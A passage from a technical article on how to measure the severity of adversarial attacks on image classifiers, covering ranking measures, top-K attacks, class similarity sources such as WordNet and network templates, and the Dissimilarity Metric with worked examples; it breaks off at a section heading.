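A search engine also produces a ranked list, and mistakes near the top matter most because users rarely read to the bottom. Brama and colleagues adapted two measures of search quality to classifiers, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) and reciprocal rank. In search, each result $k$ has a gain $g_k$, which says how relevant it is, and the score discounts that gain according to the result's rank $r_k$:

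$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_k \frac{g_k}{\log_2(r_k + 1)} \qquad \mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG\ of\ the\ ideal\ order}}$$

For a classifier under attack, the probabilities for the clean image can serve as the gains, which makes the clean order the ideal one. NDCG is then 1 if the attack preserves this order, and falls as the attack changes it. On the beagle image, it is 0.84 for the Swap attack, 0.66 for the Bury attack and 0.69 for the Bus attack. Unlike OLNR, NDCG distinguishes the Swap attack from the Bus attack, because the Bus attack also pushes basset and the other leading classes down a place. But NDCG is harder to interpret, because you can't tell from a value of 0.69 where the correct class ended up or what replaced it.

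Reciprocal rank is one divided by the rank of the correct class, here 0.5 for the Swap attack, 0.17 for the Bury attack and 0.5 for the Bus attack. Brama and colleagues adapt it to show how far a defence restores the original label. If a defence lifts beagle from sixth place to second, accuracy stays at zero, but reciprocal rank rises from 0.17 to 0.5. The measure is sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking but barely registers those further down. A fall from rank 500 to rank 1,000 lowers it only from 0.002 to 0.001. It is therefore better suited to evaluating a system that shows users a few leading labels than to comparing how far two strong attacks push the correct class down the ranking.

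Brama and colleagues tested their measures on VGG19 with ImageNet images, five attacks and three defences. They found the measures more informative than the usual classification measures, and better at telling one attack or defence from another. That helps in comparing methods with similar accuracy, but it doesn't establish that a lower NDCG means a more harmful error.

### Attacks on the whole list

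Some attackers have reason to care about more than the top label. Services such as Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition return several labels for an image, as Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *GSBA^K*. After the Swap attack, a user of such a service would still see "beagle" in second place. An untargeted top-$K$ attack therefore has to push the correct class out of the top $K$, the same condition that FR@K counts. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) extends DeepFool to do this, combining the directions towards several boundaries and repeating the step until the correct class has left the top $k$. *GSBA^K* achieves the same result without gradients by estimating the direction from the probabilities the classifier returns.

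An ordered top-$K$ attack goes further and dictates which classes fill the leading places, and in what order. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019) introduced the problem. For a list of targets $t_1, \dots, t_K$, the attacked image must satisfy

$$z_{t_1} > z_{t_2} > \dots > z_{t_K} > z_j \quad \text{for every other class } j$$

On the beagle image, the Bus attack satisfies the one-item list "school bus" but fails the list "school bus, fire engine", because beagle ranks second. A successful ordered attack guarantees only that the correct class is at rank $K+1$ or lower.

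The most effective method so far for long lists is probably RisingAttacK, from Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu's *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (2025). It treats the network as linear around the current image, which turns the required order into a set of linear inequalities in the pixels. It then finds a small change that satisfies them, updates the image and repeats. With 1,000 classes and about 150,000 pixel values, the full problem is too large to solve at each step, so RisingAttacK shortens the list of scores and searches only among combinations of the image patterns that affect the ranking.

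Paniagua and colleagues tested RisingAttacK on 1,000 images, one for each ImageNet class, using five random target lists of each length per image. With 30 targets and 60 steps, RisingAttacK produced the exact order in 66% of attempts on ResNet-50, compared with 21% for the earlier method QuadAttacK. On the vision transformer ViT-B, the rates were 95% and 33%. For lists this long, however, the largest pixel change on ResNet-50 averaged about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale, above the limit of 8 that Paniagua and colleagues use for changes too small to see. RisingAttacK stayed under that limit for lists of up to 20 targets on ResNet-50, but only up to 10 on DenseNet-121.

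To compare two methods they combine success rate (ASR) and perturbation size in a figure of merit:

$$\mathrm{FoM} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_1}{\mathrm{ASR}_2} \cdot \frac{1}{3}\sum_{p \in \{1,2,\infty\}} \frac{\ell_p^{(2)}}{\ell_p^{(1)}}$$

Here $\ell_p^{(1)}$ and $\ell_p^{(2)}$ are the average sizes of the two methods' successful perturbations. A value above 1 favours method 1. For the 30-target test on ResNet-50, RisingAttacK succeeded 3.2 times as often with perturbations about half the size, so the value is 6.5.

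The figure of merit combines success rate with perturbation size, so an attack can score well even if it often fails. With five targets and 60 steps on ViT-B, RisingAttacK succeeded in 57% of attempts and QuadAttacK in 99.8%. RisingAttacK still came out ahead, at 1.76, because its successful perturbations were about a third the size of QuadAttacK's. Somebody who needs the attack to work on nearly every image would choose QuadAttacK. The figure also does not measure severity, so a target list of five dog breeds counts the same as a list of five vehicles.

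### Where rank and severity part

A high OLNR means that an attack removed most of the support for the old label from the final scores, but other evidence may remain deeper in the network. Ganeshan and colleagues made adversarial images on Inception v3 and gave them to a captioning system built on a version of the same network. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which compares them with human-written ones. Clean images scored 103 and pure noise 3. PGD against the predicted class lowered the score to 48, PGD towards the least likely class to 47, and FDA to 5. The two PGD attacks had almost the same effect on captions, yet their mean OLNRs were very different, 525 and 92, in the classification test on Inception v3, which used a smaller perturbation limit. The captioning system still got useful information from images whose old label had probably fallen hundreds of places.

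OLNR also doesn't measure which label replaced the old one. The Bury attack has the worst possible OLNR even though it only turns a beagle into a basset. Real attacks make similar swaps. PGD had the largest area in Mopuri and colleagues' test, 0.83 on GoogLeNet. In 800 images from 117 dog classes, they found that image-specific attacks on that network, including PGD, often turned one breed into another.

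NLOR depends on the new label, and on the beagle image it does distinguish the Bus attack from the others. But it uses the ranking for a single photograph, which reflects everything in the picture. If somebody had photographed the beagle through the window of a school bus, "school bus" might have ranked second, giving the same wrong label an NLOR of 2. A real example is Brama and colleagues' image of a toy poodle, for which seat belt was among the top five classes. Visual resemblance can have the same effect. Under DeepFool, GoogLeNet mistook brain coral, a marine animal, for jackfruit, a fruit that looks similar and was second in its ranking for the clean image.

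A measure can score the new label the same way for every photograph only if it uses a fixed similarity for each pair of classes. Mopuri and colleagues' threshold scores use fixed similarities, and so does the Dissimilarity Metric that Filus and Cruz-Duarte apply to targeted attacks.

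## How can the distance between two classes be measured?

A fixed scale of class distance can be stored in a table with one row and one column for each class. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the similarity of classes $i$ and $j$, and the diagonal entries are 1 because every class is identical to itself. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, call this table a class similarity matrix. For ImageNet, it has a million entries, covering 499,500 pairs of different classes. Sorting the row for "beagle" from high to low ranks the other classes from nearest to farthest.

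The similarity between two classes can come from the classifier's weights, labelled images, the classifier's past errors, WordNet or a language model. These sources measure different things, so the choice of source can change which errors count as severe.

### The classifier's own weights

Mopuri and colleagues measure the similarity of two classes by the cosine of the angle between their class templates, the final-layer weight vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$:

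$$\mathrm{Vis}(i,j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert w_j \rVert}$$

The value is 1 if the templates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

A template can represent its class because of how the final layer computes a logit. Apart from the constant $b_k$, the logit of class $k$ is $w_k \cdot h = \lVert w_k \rVert \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the template $w_k$ and the image's features $h$. For features of a given length, the logit is highest when they point in the same direction as the template, so this is the direction that the network has learned to associate most strongly with the class. If two templates point in almost the same direction, features that give one class a high logit tend to do the same for the other.

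Suppose a network has only two features, and its templates are (3, 1) for beagle, (2, 1) for basset and (−1, 3) for school bus. The class similarity matrix is then:

| | beagle | basset | school bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| basset | 0.99 | 1 | 0.14 |
| school bus | 0 | 0.14 | 1 |

If the constants are all zero, an image with features (3, 1) gets logits of 10 for beagle, 7 for basset and 0 for school bus. Basset comes second because its template is close to beagle's.

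The cosine between two classes' templates can be computed from the weights alone, without any images. It does not depend on the constants or the lengths of the templates, which also affect the logits. Two classes with similar templates may rarely be confused if one has a much lower constant.

Mopuri and colleagues found that 95% of the pairs of ImageNet classes in GoogLeNet had a cosine below 0.1, and the lowest was about −0.25. They also compared the similarities in four networks and found that the variance for a given pair averaged 0.0006 (a standard deviation of about 0.025), which they took as close agreement. But so many pairs fall below 0.1 that a difference of that size may be enough to change the ranking of the more distant classes.

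Templates also reflect other things that appear in the training pictures. Filus and Domańska (2025) examined 42 networks trained on ImageNet in *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories* and found "scuba diver" among the nearest classes to "tiger shark", presumably because divers photograph sharks. Labelling errors affect templates too. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class is meant to show a domestic cat, but its training folder includes many tigers, and "tiger" and "tiger cat" are among the 50 most similar pairs in the network MobileViT-S.

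### Features averaged over images

Some models have no final classifier and therefore no templates. DINOv2 learns from images without labels, and CLIP learns to match images with text. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, describe two ways to get a class similarity matrix from such a model. One is to add a classification layer and train it. The other, which they chose, is to run labelled images through the model and average the features for each class:

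$$m_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{x \in \text{class } k} h(x)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images of class $k$. The averages then replace the templates in the cosine formula. This method also works for ordinary classifiers, but it takes much more computation than reading the weights, and the result depends on the images.

### Confusion matrices

A confusion matrix records a classifier's errors. Its entry $M_{ij}$ is the number of images of class $i$ that the classifier labelled as class $j$. Filus and Żarski divide each row by its total and then set the diagonal to 1, so that for two different classes

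$$S_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{\sum_k M_{ik}}$$

Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski measure the similarity of two classes by how often a network mistakes each for the other, and average the two rates. If a network labels 6 of 50 beagles as bassets and 2 of 50 bassets as beagles, the similarity is 0.12 in one direction and 0.04 in the other, for an average of 0.08.

A confusion matrix measures which classes the network confuses, but an accurate network makes too few errors to fill it. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class. A network that is right 80% of the time makes about ten errors per class, so at least 989 of the 999 off-diagonal entries in a typical row are zero. The matrix can identify the classes nearest to a beagle, but it can't show whether a school bus is farther from a beagle than a teapot is.

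Researchers can get more errors by training on less data. *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) studies classifiers that represent each class by a code. Its decision trees made very few training errors on a small dataset called yeast. To measure class distances there, the experimenters split the data into eight parts, trained on one part at a time, counted the errors on the other seven and added up the eight confusion matrices. This fills in more of the matrix, but the errors come from weaker classifiers than the one under study.

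### WordNet

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, which arranges them in a tree. The path up from "golden retriever" passes through "dog" and "animal" to "entity". Three common measures of the distance between two classes use this tree.

Path similarity depends on the number of links $d$ on the shortest route between two classes. In NLTK, the software that Filus and Żarski used, it is

$$\mathrm{Path}(i,j) = \frac{1}{d+1}$$

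Wu-Palmer similarity uses depth, the number of levels from the top of WordNet down to a word. If $a$ is the lowest ancestor that the two classes share, then

$$\mathrm{Wup}(i,j) = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{depth}(a)}{\mathrm{depth}(i) + \mathrm{depth}(j)}$$

Hierarchical distance is the height of $a$, the lowest common ancestor of the two classes, counted upwards from the classes at the bottom of the tree. It works with any class tree. In CIFAR-100, which sorts its classes into 20 groups, the distance is 1 for two classes in the same group and 2 for classes in different groups. Some attacks and defences also use such a tree.

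Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski list the full chain of ancestors for three classes. Golden retriever is at depth 18 and garbage truck at depth 12, and their lowest shared ancestor is "whole", at depth 4. Their Wu-Palmer similarity is therefore 2 × 4 / (18 + 12), or 0.27. Coral reef, at depth 8, separates from both of them one level higher, at "object". These are the values for all three pairs, calculated from the listed chains:

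| Pair | Lowest shared ancestor | Wu-Palmer | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| golden retriever, garbage truck | whole (depth 4) | 0.27 | 0.043 |
| coral reef, garbage truck | object (depth 3) | 0.30 | 0.067 |
| golden retriever, coral reef | object (depth 3) | 0.23 | 0.048 |

The three measures put these pairs in three different orders. By hierarchical distance, the retriever and the truck are the closest pair, because "whole" is below "object". By Wu-Palmer and path similarity, the truck is closer to the reef than to the retriever. This is mainly because WordNet divides animals very finely, with 14 steps from "whole" down to "golden retriever" but only five from "object" to "coral reef". (Software may return slightly different values, since WordNet gives some words more than one parent. "Dog", for instance, comes under both "canine" and "domestic animal".)

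Researchers have not settled on one measure. Filus and Żarski use path similarity, citing a comparison in which it matched human judgements of relatedness better than other measures. Mopuri and colleagues use Wu-Palmer similarity, as do Filus and Cruz-Duarte.

WordNet also produces many ties among distant classes. Every class at depth 12 that separates from the golden retriever at "whole", such as a truck, has the same Wu-Palmer similarity to it, 0.27. ImageNet's hundreds of manufactured objects therefore share only a few values. Filus and Cruz-Duarte point out that the order of tied classes depends on the sorting algorithm. The last class in a beagle's row may be there only because of how ties were sorted, which is a problem for anyone who wants to target the farthest class.

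For datasets not based on WordNet, someone also has to match each label to the right WordNet entry. When Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski did this for CIFAR-100, the default entry for "plate" was home plate, the base in baseball, and they had to correct it by hand.

### Class names and language models

A language model can turn a class name into a vector, called an embedding, such that words with related uses tend to get similar vectors. Filus and Cruz-Duarte embedded the names of the ImageNet classes with BERT and TinyLLAMA, which learned from text alone, and with the text part of CLIP. With $e_i$ for the embedding of class $i$'s name, the similarity is again a cosine:

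$$\mathrm{cs}(i,j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_j \rVert}$$

This requires only a list of class names, so nobody has to match labels to WordNet entries. Exact ties are rare because the values are continuous. The same matrix can also be used for every classifier under test, whereas templates give each network its own scale.

However, a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", the bird and the machine, and they get the same embedding unless a description is added. The embeddings also reflect how people use the words, which may have little to do with what the objects look like or the consequences of confusing them.

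### Scores with a cut-off

Mopuri and colleagues used two of these sources to score attacks. Their first score, QI-Wup (quantized inverse Wu-Palmer similarity), counts a label change only if the old and new labels are far enough apart in WordNet:

$$\text{QI-Wup} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Wup}(\text{pre}, \text{post}) < 0.7 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second, QI-Vis, does the same with the cosine of the templates and a cut-off of 0.1. The scores for each attack are averages over the same images used for FR@K.

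Mopuri and colleagues chose both cut-offs so that about 95% of all pairs of ImageNet classes fall below them: 0.7 for Wu-Palmer similarity and 0.1 for template cosine in GoogLeNet. The Wu-Palmer cut-off is higher because Wu-Palmer values are generally higher, with half of all pairs above 0.4. A wrong label picked at random would therefore count as damage about 95% of the time, though less often for a dog, which has many close neighbours.

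Measured by QI-Wup, universal perturbations consistently did more semantic damage than attacks computed for each image separately. Mopuri and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labels that universal perturbations produce. When they applied one to all 50,000 validation images, GoogLeNet's predictions covered only 17% of the classes. If images of every kind receive the same few labels, those labels can't be close to most of the images' original classes. Among the image-specific attacks, repeated FGSM towards the least likely class did the most semantic damage, while DeepFool and CW generally did the least.

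The two scores can also rank the networks' vulnerability differently. Of the four networks tested, ResNet-152 had the lowest QI-Wup and the highest QI-Vis, so its errors were relatively mild when measured by WordNet but severe when measured by the network's own cosines. The cut-off may partly explain this, because Mopuri and colleagues set it using GoogLeNet's cosines and applied it to all four networks. If ResNet-152's cosines are generally lower, more of its errors will fall below 0.1.

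QI-Vis and QI-Wup disagree, for example, about GoogLeNet's confusion of brain coral with jackfruit. The cosine similarity of the two classes' templates is 0.23, which puts them among the most similar 5% of pairs, so QI-Vis scores the error 0. Their Wu-Palmer similarity is only 0.46, so QI-Wup scores it 1. The templates are better for judging whether the attack merely exploited a resemblance that the network had already learned, while WordNet is better when it matters that the system mistook an animal for a fruit.

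A cut-off also discards most of the information in the similarities. QI-Wup treats brain coral and jackfruit, at 0.46, the same as golden retriever and garbage truck, at 0.27, but gives opposite scores to pairs at 0.69 and 0.71. When Mopuri and colleagues lowered the cut-off for VGG-19, the attacks became almost impossible to tell apart, while a higher cut-off showed finer differences. They suggest choosing the cut-off according to how much confusion a particular application can tolerate. That makes sense when the tolerance is known, but it makes general comparisons between attacks harder.

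### How far the sources agree

Filus and Żarski compare two class similarity matrices with what they call the similarity alignment index. They leave out the diagonal, rescale the other entries in each matrix to run from 0 to 1, and take the cosine of the two matrices as if each were one long vector. With $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ for the rescaled entries,

$$\mathrm{SAI} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} a_{ij} b_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} a_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} b_{ij}^2}}$$

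Identical matrices score 1, but unrelated matrices still score above 0 because none of the entries is negative. For example, two matrices of independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75.

Filus and Żarski used Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class version of ImageNet. For the network MobileNetV2, the index between the templates and the averaged image features was 0.92 to 0.95 throughout training. Whether the features came from training or test images made almost no difference. Averaged features therefore seem a reasonable substitute for templates, at least in this network.

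The index was lower between networks and WordNet. The networks trained as classifiers all scored above 0.8, with a maximum of about 0.84. With averaged features, DINOv2 scored 0.85 and CLIP 0.82. DINOv2 did as well as the others even though it learned without labels. But a score of 0.75 is possible by chance, so scores a little above 0.8 are weak evidence of agreement.

Filus and Domańska's study of 42 networks supports this more cautious reading. The cosine between the networks' matrices and WordNet's ranged from 0.82 to 0.86, but the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.38. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the pairs and is close to 0 when two orders are unrelated. The cosine and Spearman figures were 0.82 and 0.08 for MobileViT-small, and 0.86 and 0.38 for VGG19. The Spearman figures are more relevant to any severity measure that depends on the order of the classes.

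Filus and Domańska found that the networks and WordNet agree on the broad structure, with animals close to other animals and objects close to other objects. WordNet's ties probably account for some of the disagreement about order. But even the nearest classes can differ, as these examples show:

| Class | Nearest in WordNet (path) | Nearest in ResNet101 (templates) |
|---|---|---|
| tiger shark | hammerhead, white shark, electric ray | white shark, hammerhead, scuba diver |
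| alp | volcano, promontory, cliff | valley, ski, mountain bike |
| sleeping bag | mailbag, backpack, purse | mountain tent, stretcher, studio couch |
| ski | lighter, pick, remote control | snowmobile, alp, ski mask |

The two sources give largely the same neighbours for sharks. For skis, WordNet lists only other manufactured objects, while the network lists things that appear with skis in snowy pictures. Most people would probably find the network's list more sensible, though a ski mask isn't similar to a ski in any ordinary sense.

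Networks agree more closely with others from the same design family, and more closely on animals than on all classes together. Small networks designed for mobile devices differ most from the rest. A severity score based on one network's templates may therefore not apply to another network.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte tested how well language models match the templates of three vision networks. For each ImageNet class, they took the classes that a source ranked nearest and farthest, and checked where the network itself ranked them. For the nearest class, CLIP and Wu-Palmer matched the networks best and TinyLLAMA matched them worst. CLIP was also best at finding a class that the networks placed far away.

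### Do similar templates predict errors?

If a network mostly confuses classes with similar templates, its weights contain information about its likely mistakes. *Semantic Depth Matters* tests whether eight networks confuse classes in this way. For each network, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski made one similarity matrix from the templates and another from the confusion matrix. They reduced each matrix to a maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the highest total similarity that connects all the classes without forming a loop. In some versions, they first divided the classes into clusters and built a tree within each. They then measured the share of links in one graph that also appeared in the other.

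They also calculated the average WordNet depth of the lowest shared ancestor of two linked classes. Without clustering, this depth was between 7.1 and 7.6 for the eight networks, and about 8.5 when they built the graph from WordNet's own similarities. They describe a depth of 7 to 9 as specific, which is debatable because on the golden retriever's chain, depth 7 is only "animal" and depth 8 is "chordate".

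Networks with deeper template links made errors that matched their templates better. This relationship was clearest when the match was measured as the share of template links that also appeared among the confusions, and it was stronger on Mini-ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski conclude that, where the match is close, the weights alone can be enough to predict which errors to expect.

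But eight networks are a small sample, and a spanning tree for 100 classes has only 99 links, out of 4,950 possible pairs. The result is about near neighbours and doesn't test whether the order of distant classes means anything. It also concerns errors on clean images, and an attack may push an image towards classes that the network would rarely predict without the attack.

Filus and Żarski also tracked this relationship during training. The match between templates and confusions rose quickly, peaked after about 25 passes through the training data, and then declined. Part of the decline comes from the measure itself, because a better network makes fewer errors and leaves more zeros in its confusion matrix. But the remaining errors also shifted slightly towards less similar classes. Filus and Żarski suggest that the network had by then stopped making the more obvious confusions, and that the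 remaining errors were on unusual or mislabelled images.

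## How does the Dissimilarity Metric turn class similarity into a severity score?

The Dissimilarity Metric (DM) uses a class similarity matrix to rank all classes from most to least similar to each ground-truth label. It scores a prediction by its place in that ranking. Unlike the scores of Mopuri and colleagues, DM has no cut-off, so a predicted class ranked 400th is scored as a more severe error than one ranked 200th.

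*NetSat* (Filus and Domańska, 2023) introduced DM together with the network saturation attack. Ganeshan and colleagues had noted that most attacks optimise something tied to the network's output, such as the probability of a class. NetSat instead disrupts the feature maps, the grids of values that the inner layers compute from an image. It has no target label, so it has no targeted success rate (TSR), and DM supplements its fooling rate (FR).

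The notes to the published code, iitis' *NetSat* (2023), describe DM as a measure of an attack's "semantic damage". This is a little misleading, because the original DM takes its similarities from the attacked network's templates, and those also reflect which things appear together in its training pictures.

### The calculation

Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, another version of their study of training, give the full procedure:

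1. Sort each row of the class similarity matrix from most to least similar. The class itself comes first, at rank 0, and the least similar class comes last, at rank $C-1$, where $C$ is the number of classes.
2. For each image, find the post-attack label in the row for the ground-truth label and note its rank $r$.
3. Average the ranks over all $N$ images.
4. Divide by $C-1$, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

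As a formula, this is

$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{1}{N(C-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(\text{truth}_i, \text{post}_i)$$

The ranks have to start at 0. If they started at 1, a perfect classifier would score above 0 and the worst possible one above 1. (One sentence in the paper's appendix has the rows sorted by increasing similarity, but the rest of the description requires decreasing order.)

Suppose a classifier has five classes, and its row for "tabby cat" contains these invented similarities:

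| Rank | Class | Similarity to tabby cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | tabby cat | 1 |
| 1 | tiger cat | 0.60 |
| 2 | husky | 0.25 |
| 3 | minivan | 0.02 |
| 4 | school bus | 0.01 |

An attacker takes ten pictures of tabby cats, all of which the classifier labels correctly, and tries to make it label them as school buses. Here are four possible results:

| Post-attack labels | FR | TSR | Sum of ranks | DM |
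|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten tiger cats | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.25 |
| ten minivans | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0.75 |
| ten huskies | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0.5 |
| five school buses, five tabby cats | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 |

The first three attacks have the same FR and TSR. DM gives them different scores, and the attack that produced minivans scores three times as high as the one that produced tiger cats. But DM gives the last two attacks the same score, although one misclassified every image mildly and the other misclassified half of them as badly as possible.

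The calculation takes little compute because, once the rows are sorted, scoring an image only requires looking up one number. When Filus and Żarski computed DM and several other similarity measures throughout training, these calculations took about 0.3% of the training time for MobileNetV2.

### What the values mean

Correctly classified images have rank 0 and add nothing to the sum. If the classifier gets $M$ of the $N$ images wrong, DM therefore splits into two factors:

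$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{M}{N} \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{errors}} \frac{r}{C-1}$$

The first factor is the error rate under attack, which is one minus robust accuracy. The second is errors-only severity, the mean normalised rank of the wrong labels. The factors are 0.5 and 1 for the attack that produced five school buses, and 1 and 0.5 for the attack that produced ten huskies.

Since the second factor can't exceed 1, DM can't exceed the error rate. An attack with a DM of 0.3 must have caused, or left in place, errors on at least 30% of the images. But an attack can make the classifier fail on every image and still have a DM close to 0. If the classifier gave every ImageNet image the label of the nearest wrong class, DM would be 1/999, or about 0.001. Filus and Cruz-Duarte call this the perfect value for an attack that targets the most similar class.

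A DM of 0.001 is therefore ambiguous. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, it could mean that all received the nearest wrong label, or that 999 stayed correct and one was assigned to the farthest class. Anyone who reports DM should also report robust accuracy, which distinguishes these cases.

A classifier that picks a class uniformly at random has an expected DM of 0.5, because the ranks 0 to $C-1$ are equally likely and their mean, $(C-1)/2$, is divided by $C-1$. So a DM of 0.5 can mean that the attack has removed all useful information from the output. Scores well above 0.5 are possible only if the wrong labels are systematically far from the truth, and even attacks that target classes very dissimilar to the true one have seldom produced such scores.

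Some attacks instead make a classifier give nearly every image the same label, as universal perturbations do to some degree. DM then depends on which label it is. In the earlier example with templates for three classes, basset is very close to beagle and slightly similar to school bus, while beagle and school bus have a similarity of 0. With equal numbers of images of each class, a classifier that always answers "basset" has a DM of 0.33 and one that always answers "school bus" has a DM of 0.67, although both outputs are equally uninformative. The average DM across all possible choices of that single label is 0.5, as for random guessing, but a class that ranks fairly high in many rows of the similarity matrix gives a lower score.

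The score also depends on the number of classes. Misclassifying an input as the nearest class scores 0.25 with five classes, 0.11 with the ten in CIFAR-10 and 0.001 with the thousand in ImageNet. DM values are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of classes, especially when most errors are mild.

### Effects of using ranks

DM uses only the order of the similarities, not their size. In the tabby cat's row, minivan and school bus have almost the same similarity, 0.02 and 0.01, while tiger cat and husky are far apart, at 0.60 and 0.25. Yet an image's score rises by the same 0.25 whether the predicted class changes from tiger cat to husky or from minivan to school bus.

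Because DM uses ranks, it doesn't depend on the scale of the similarity source. If one network's template cosines are generally lower than another's, the ranks don't change as long as the order stays the same.

The disadvantage is that most of the scale separates classes that the network hardly distinguishes. In GoogLeNet, Mopuri and colleagues found that 95% of class pairs had a cosine between about −0.25 and 0.1. In an average row, these pairs fill about 950 of the 999 places, so they cover the DM scale from 0.05 to 1. The cosine for the same pair typically varies by about 0.025 between networks. If the cosines were spread evenly over the range from −0.25 to 0.1, a shift of that size would move a class nearly 70 places, and it would move a class further where the cosines crowd together. Averaging over many images reduces some of this noise, but small differences in DM between two networks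 probably don't mean much.

Ranks also depend on how many similar classes a dataset contains. If the other dogs, about 12% of ImageNet's classes, fill the first places in a beagle's row, mistaking a beagle for the least similar breed scores about 0.12. Ozbulak and colleagues counted only four kinds of aircraft. If the other three come first in an airliner's row, mistaking an airliner for the next class, which isn't an aircraft, scores only 0.004. By DM, the confusion between two dogs would be about 30 times as severe. If ImageNet had fewer breeds, the dogs' score would be lower, even with the same pictures and the same error.

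DM is also asymmetric, even when the similarities are symmetric. In the three-class matrix, basset and school bus have a similarity of 0.14. For an image of a basset, school bus is the less similar of the two wrong labels, so this error scores 1. For an image of a school bus, basset is the more similar wrong label, because beagle has a similarity of 0, so this error scores only 0.5. The asymmetry makes sense for judging how bad a label is compared with the other wrong labels the image could have received, but it doesn't show which of the two errors has worse consequences.

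Ties in WordNet similarity also affect the score. If 300 manufactured objects tie in the golden retriever's row, mistaking a retriever for one of them could score 0.6 or 0.9, depending on how the software sorts them. A common remedy in statistics is to give every tied class the average of the ranks the group occupies. Scores then no longer depend on how the software sorts ties, though the worst possible score falls below 1 in any row where the last places are tied.

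A tie at the top of a row can give a correct prediction a score above 0. If similarities are based on names alone, the bird "crane" and the machine "crane" tie, and the software may put the machine first in the bird's row. A correctly labelled bird would then have rank 1. Experimenters can avoid this by fixing each class at rank 0 in its own row before sorting the others.

The same predictions can have different DM values depending on the source of the class similarities. Filus and Cruz-Duarte chose their targets with language models and WordNet but computed DM from the templates of the network under attack. Their scores therefore show how remote each network's errors are according to its own class similarities.

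### Errors from before the attack

Like robust accuracy, DM reflects errors that the classifier made before the attack. Filus and Cruz-Duarte ran five attacks on three networks, and in one set of 15 runs the target was the class that CLIP placed farthest from the true class. In the weakest of these runs, which used the CW attack, only 0.57% of the labels changed. DM was at least 0.0124 in all 15 runs, but the changed labels in the weakest run can account for at most 0.0057, because each adds at most $1/N$. More than half of the DM in that run must therefore have come from errors that were there before the attack.

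Errors that the classifier already makes on clean images hardly matter for strong attacks, which change nearly every label. For weak attacks, we can account for them by also computing DM on the clean images and reporting the increase. If the clean DM is 0.010 and the DM under attack is 0.012, the attack added 0.002. The increase can be negative, for example if the attack corrects some labels or replaces severe errors with milder ones. Many evaluations test only on images that the classifier gets right, which makes the clean DM zero.

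### The inverse score

The same calculation works without an attack. Filus and Żarski use it to judge ordinary classifiers, and turn it around so that higher is better:

$$\mathrm{IDM} = 1 - \mathrm{DM}$$

The inverse Dissimilarity Metric (IDM) can be computed from a network's own templates or from WordNet's path similarity. The template version shows whether a network confuses classes it has learned to treat as similar, and the WordNet version shows whether its errors make sense by an outside standard.

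They also use an errors-only version. Their paper gives it as $\mathrm{DM}/(1-\text{accuracy})$, but this ratio is errors-only severity, which rises as the errors get worse. The inverse version has to be

$$\mathrm{IDM}_{\text{errors}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{DM}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

Filus and Żarski trained six networks from scratch on the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet. The WordNet-based IDM rose quickly and settled at about 0.9 or more. When computed only on misclassifications, it peaked early and then declined slightly to about 0.75.

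These figures look better than they are, because random guessing already scores 0.5. An errors-only score of 0.75 means that the average wrong label ranked about 25th among the 99 wrong classes, halfway between random guessing and the best possible error. Dividing the overall DM by the mean normalised rank of the errors gives the error rate. If these are 0.1 and 0.25, the network misclassifies 40% of images even though its IDM is 0.9.

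As a check, Filus and Żarski trained one of the networks, a vision transformer, with a learning rate so high that it learned very little. Its errors lay, on average, about halfway down the class order, whether that order came from WordNet or from the network's own templates. Guessing would produce roughly the same result, which suggests that the 0.75 of the successful networks reflects something they learned.

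To test their suggestion that the late decline comes from unusual or mislabelled images, Filus and Żarski looked at individual mistakes by MobileNetV2. After five passes through the training data, it labelled a clear picture of a missile as a dalmatian and a tobacco shop as a school bus. After 50 passes, typical errors were a Tibetan mastiff labelled as a Newfoundland, another large dog, and a frying pan that the model labelled correctly but the dataset listed as a "wok". After 299 passes, the remaining errors included difficult pictures assigned to remote classes, such as a golden retriever inside a plastic box labelled "dome" and a blurred golden retriever labelled "electric guitar".

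They also compared the average features of the misclassified images of each class with the average for all images of that class. For training images, the cosine similarity between the two fell from 0.98 after seven passes to 0.86 after 299, which is consistent with later errors being on unusual pictures. For test images, it fell only from 0.98 to 0.95. Part of the change may also be noise, because a better network makes fewer errors and so leaves fewer images to average.

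If this explanation is right, the average over errors got worse because mild errors disappeared, even if no single error became more severe.

### Why errors-only averages can mislead

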